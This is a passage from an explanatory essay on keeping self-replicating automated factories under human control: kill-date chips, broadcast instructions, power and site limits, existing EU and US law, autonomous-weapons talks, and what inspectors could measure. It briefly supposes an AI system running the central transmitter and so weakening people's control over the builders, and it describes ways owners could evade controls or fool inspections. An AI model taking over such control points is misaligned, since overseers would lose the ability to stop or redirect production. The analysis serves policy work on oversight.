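On Earth, the imported part would need to be hard to make, replace and stockpile. Chips are hard to make and replace, but they are easy to stockpile because they are light and keep well, and some already reach sanctioned buyers. Giving devices a termination date could partly solve this. Freitas and Merkle report that this is among the design principles from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology. A chip that stopped working after a year unless its supplier renewed the licence would be much harder to hoard, and would let the supplier stop existing factories as well as new ones.

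The buyer would then have a strong reason to find a substitute. Redesigning the factory so that each copy needs 2 tons of imports instead of 4 would double the number of copies it could make from the same stock. Governments also pay for domestic chip plants to gradually end their dependence on foreign suppliers. Control over chips could therefore be very effective against a hostile company but would achieve little against a state with its own chip plants.

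### Sending the instructions from outside

In the broadcast architecture, a central computer sends each instruction to the construction machines when they need it. The machines store no plans of their own and stop when the signal stops. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, where the nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which make proteins. Each ribosome only has to follow its instructions, so it can be much simpler than a complete cell.

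This arrangement would protect three of the four powers. Whoever runs the central computer could stop the machines, change the product, or refuse to send the plans for another factory. Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe" because the builders cannot act alone, especially if the central computer is large and under direct human control.

Controlling builders by sending them instructions is less safe if they can record what they receive. The lunar factory's 34-gigabyte description, sent evenly over a year, is about 8,600 bits a second, so even a slow radio link could carry it. But a factory with enough memory could save the whole plan and use it again. The builders would therefore need very little memory, or receivers that accept each instruction only once, and an owner with engineers could replace either.

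The broadcast architecture also gives great power to whoever controls the transmitter. If an AI system ran the central computer, people might have less control over the builders than if each builder stored its own fixed plan. An owner could use the transmitter to switch a thousand factories from making pumps to making weapons in an afternoon. Requiring two organisations to approve each new plan would reduce this danger, though either could then block changes that everyone else wanted.

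Ellery and Eiben suggest something similar for manufacturing, with one central plant building all the robots. Closing the plant would stop reproduction, but robots already built would keep operating. Ellery and Eiben would also prevent the robots from transmitting to one another, so that they could not pool their computing power. The robots would still need some way to report to people, who otherwise could not know what the robots were doing.

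### Limits on energy and sites

A site's power supply limits how many factories can run at once. Freitas and Merkle put the lunar factory's initial power needs at 1.7 megawatts, so a 17-megawatt grid connection would support ten factories with the same needs. The electricity company could also disconnect the site if its owner broke the rules. This is one of the few ways to stop production that a hostile owner would not control.

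Such a limit fails if the machines generate their own power. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea of solar-powered robots that would copy themselves in the Arizona desert. Within a few years they would form a one-gigawatt power station, and every new robot would add to the supply.

A gigawatt of solar panels covers roughly 20 square kilometres, which would be easy to see from a satellite, so limiting sites would control solar-powered growth better than limiting grid connections. Planning permission already gives local authorities some say over the expansion of ordinary factories, although they usually consider traffic, noise and pollution rather than who or what decided to build the plant.

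### What existing law requires

| Rule | What it requires of people | Does it cover what a factory makes or whether it expands? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers must show that their machines are safe | No |
| ISO 10218 | Designers provide ways to stop a robot and protect people near it | No |
| EU AI Act | People must be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk AI systems | Only indirectly, if the system counts as high-risk |
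| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgement over the use of force | It covers which weapons the military may develop, not how factories make them |

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly note, and replaces an older EU directive. It is meant to protect health and safety. If anything, it favours automation, since it requires designers to limit the need for operators to intervene. It also requires unsupervised machines to give a warning by sound or light if a fault could endanger people, but this would be little help to a manager miles away.

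HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communications equipment, describes a more useful provision, which requires autonomous mobile machines to let a supervisor receive information and stop them from a distance. This protects people's power to know what a machine is doing and to stop it, but it applies only to individual machines.

The regulation counts any person or company that builds machinery for its own use as a manufacturer, so a company whose robots built more robots for its own plants would have to show that the new ones were safe. The regulation would not limit how many safe robots the company could build. It excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military purposes, so some purpose-built drone factories might fall outside it.

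The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest requirements, including human oversight, to systems it classes as high-risk. One way to fall into this class is to be a safety component of certain products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to its preamble, systems meant solely for automation or performance optimisation do not have a safety function. An agent that only plans production would probably not qualify as high-risk by this route, even if it decided what a whole factory made.

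The AI Act treats agents that manage workers differently, listing certain systems for hiring people, assigning tasks or monitoring performance as high-risk in their own right. Under the current rules, software that directed 100 furniture workers might need human oversight. Replacing the workers with robots could remove that requirement, because the law is protecting the workers from the software, not society's control over production.

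Even these requirements are not yet in force. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives their new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. For machinery, Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will go into the Machinery Regulation instead. The AI Act also exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

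Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to review certain weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. This gives people some control over which designs reach a factory. The directive has no rules on whether people or machines make an approved weapon, or on how many they make.

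### Would rules on autonomous weapons cover factories?

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". Campaigners had wanted more, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

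The debate over regulating "killer robots" is about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that a remotely operated drone may leave those decisions entirely to a person. The definition would therefore cover a hand-built drone that chose its own targets, but not an unstaffed factory that made remotely operated ones.

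The instrument could still affect manufacturing if it banned the production of some weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans production as well as use. But a similar ban would apply equally to factories with and without staff, and countries could still automate the production of any weapon that remained legal.

### The case for limits

None of these existing legal rules requires a person to approve an automated factory's expansion. The strongest reason to add that requirement early is that control becomes harder to recover as machines take over repairs, design and management. Tightening the rules after factories had spread would be much harder than relaxing them. Freeman Dyson found the Foresight Institute's principles "a bit too cautious", but said people could relax them later as they gained experience.

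The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is a poor test of whether a system could grow out of control or fall into the wrong hands. The world's industry already reproduces itself with human help, so a law against all self-replicating production would, read literally, ban it. The law would also not cover a fully automated missile plant that never built another plant. Rules could instead apply when a system expands without human approval, or when it no longer needs anyone outside it for parts and repairs.

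Human approval causes the least proportional delay for large decisions that take a long time to carry out. If a factory takes ten months to build, a two-week review beforehand adds about 5% to the time. If a machine population doubled every ten days, requiring the same review before each doubling would lengthen the doubling time to 24 days.

The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt suggested a much stronger control, an international organisation called IntelRep with exclusive rights over self-replicating technology. Member states would prosecute anyone who broke into the machines and screen customers for signs of misuse. This would protect against many hostile private owners, but it depends on governments that might themselves want the machines for war.

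### The case against

A limit on growth could greatly reduce what the machines produce. If rules slowed a machine population from doubling every year to doubling every two years, it would grow 32-fold in ten years instead of about 1,000-fold. People would go without most of the goods the larger population could have made, including medicines, homes and power stations. Ellery thinks self-replicating machines would be so useful that it is unrealistic to expect people to give them up.

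The military objection is harder to answer. *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) reports that the US deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced a plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. The programme was called Replicator, but its weapons did not copy themselves. A government worried about a rival's numbers is unlikely to accept a 32-fold expansion if it suspects that the rival is heading for 1,000-fold.

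Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, warns that overly strict rules would put the countries that followed them at a disadvantage, while others would ignore them. He accepts that a sophisticated and determined opponent could get round most built-in controls. Even a 99.99% effective ban could leave the technology in the hands of the remaining 0.01%. Exponential growth makes this worse, because a single hidden factory could multiply.

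Jacobstein contrasts molecular manufacturing, which might use carbon as its raw material, with nuclear weapons, where controls have partly worked because the materials are scarce. The automated factories that companies could build now are closer to the nuclear case, because they need advanced chips, precise gearboxes and large machine tools, which relatively few companies make. A secret factory could not keep doubling for ten years without a growing supply of them. This dependence would end if the factory reached full closure, so an agreement would be easier to verify before then.

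### What inspectors could observe

| What inspectors measure | What it could show | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries of chips and gearboxes | Roughly how many robots the plant can make | Smuggling, old stocks, redesigned robots |
| Electricity use | Whether the plant is running extra shifts | On-site power, products that take little energy |
| Number and type of machine tools | Whether the plant could make more machinery | Tools that suit both civilian and military work |
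| Weight of materials entering and leaving | Whether some of them are going into new machines | Measurement errors |
| Records and staff interviews | Who approved products and expansions | False records, approval without real checks |

Inspectors can't reliably judge a factory's output from the size of its building. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant could go from making 10,000 robots a year to more than 52,000 by running around the clock. If each robot used six planetary gearboxes, gearbox deliveries would rise from 60,000 a year to more than 300,000. Inspectors could notice the increase by counting these deliveries, and higher electricity use would be further evidence of it.

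Machine tools are easier to track than chips because they are heavy and need regular servicing. Some manufacturers already fit advanced models with a device that locks the machine if someone moves it without permission. But a lathe that cuts pump shafts can also cut parts for a drone engine, so inspectors can learn little about what it makes from its location. They would need to see the finished parts or the programs that produced them.

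Weighing everything that enters and leaves a plant might reveal that it was secretly building more machinery. If 1,000 tons of material arrive each month and 950 tons leave as products and waste, the missing 50 tons may have gone into new machines. However, a 1% error in the scales amounts to 10 tons a month, or 120 tons a year, which is enough to hide a 100-ton factory.

Measuring a plant's chips, power and tools doesn't show whether people still make the decisions, because a plant without managers could use the same ones as a plant with them. Inspectors could test this by asking the staff to stop a line, switch it to another product and cancel an order for new equipment, then checking that each change took effect. A manager who had approved the software's plans for years without understanding them would probably struggle to do these things. An owner could prepare for a scheduled test, so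 some tests would have to be unannounced.

The timing of inspections would matter more if the machine population grew faster. A population that doubles every year grows by about 19% between quarterly inspections. One that doubles every month grows eightfold, so inspectors would need meters that report continuously or staff who stay at the plant.
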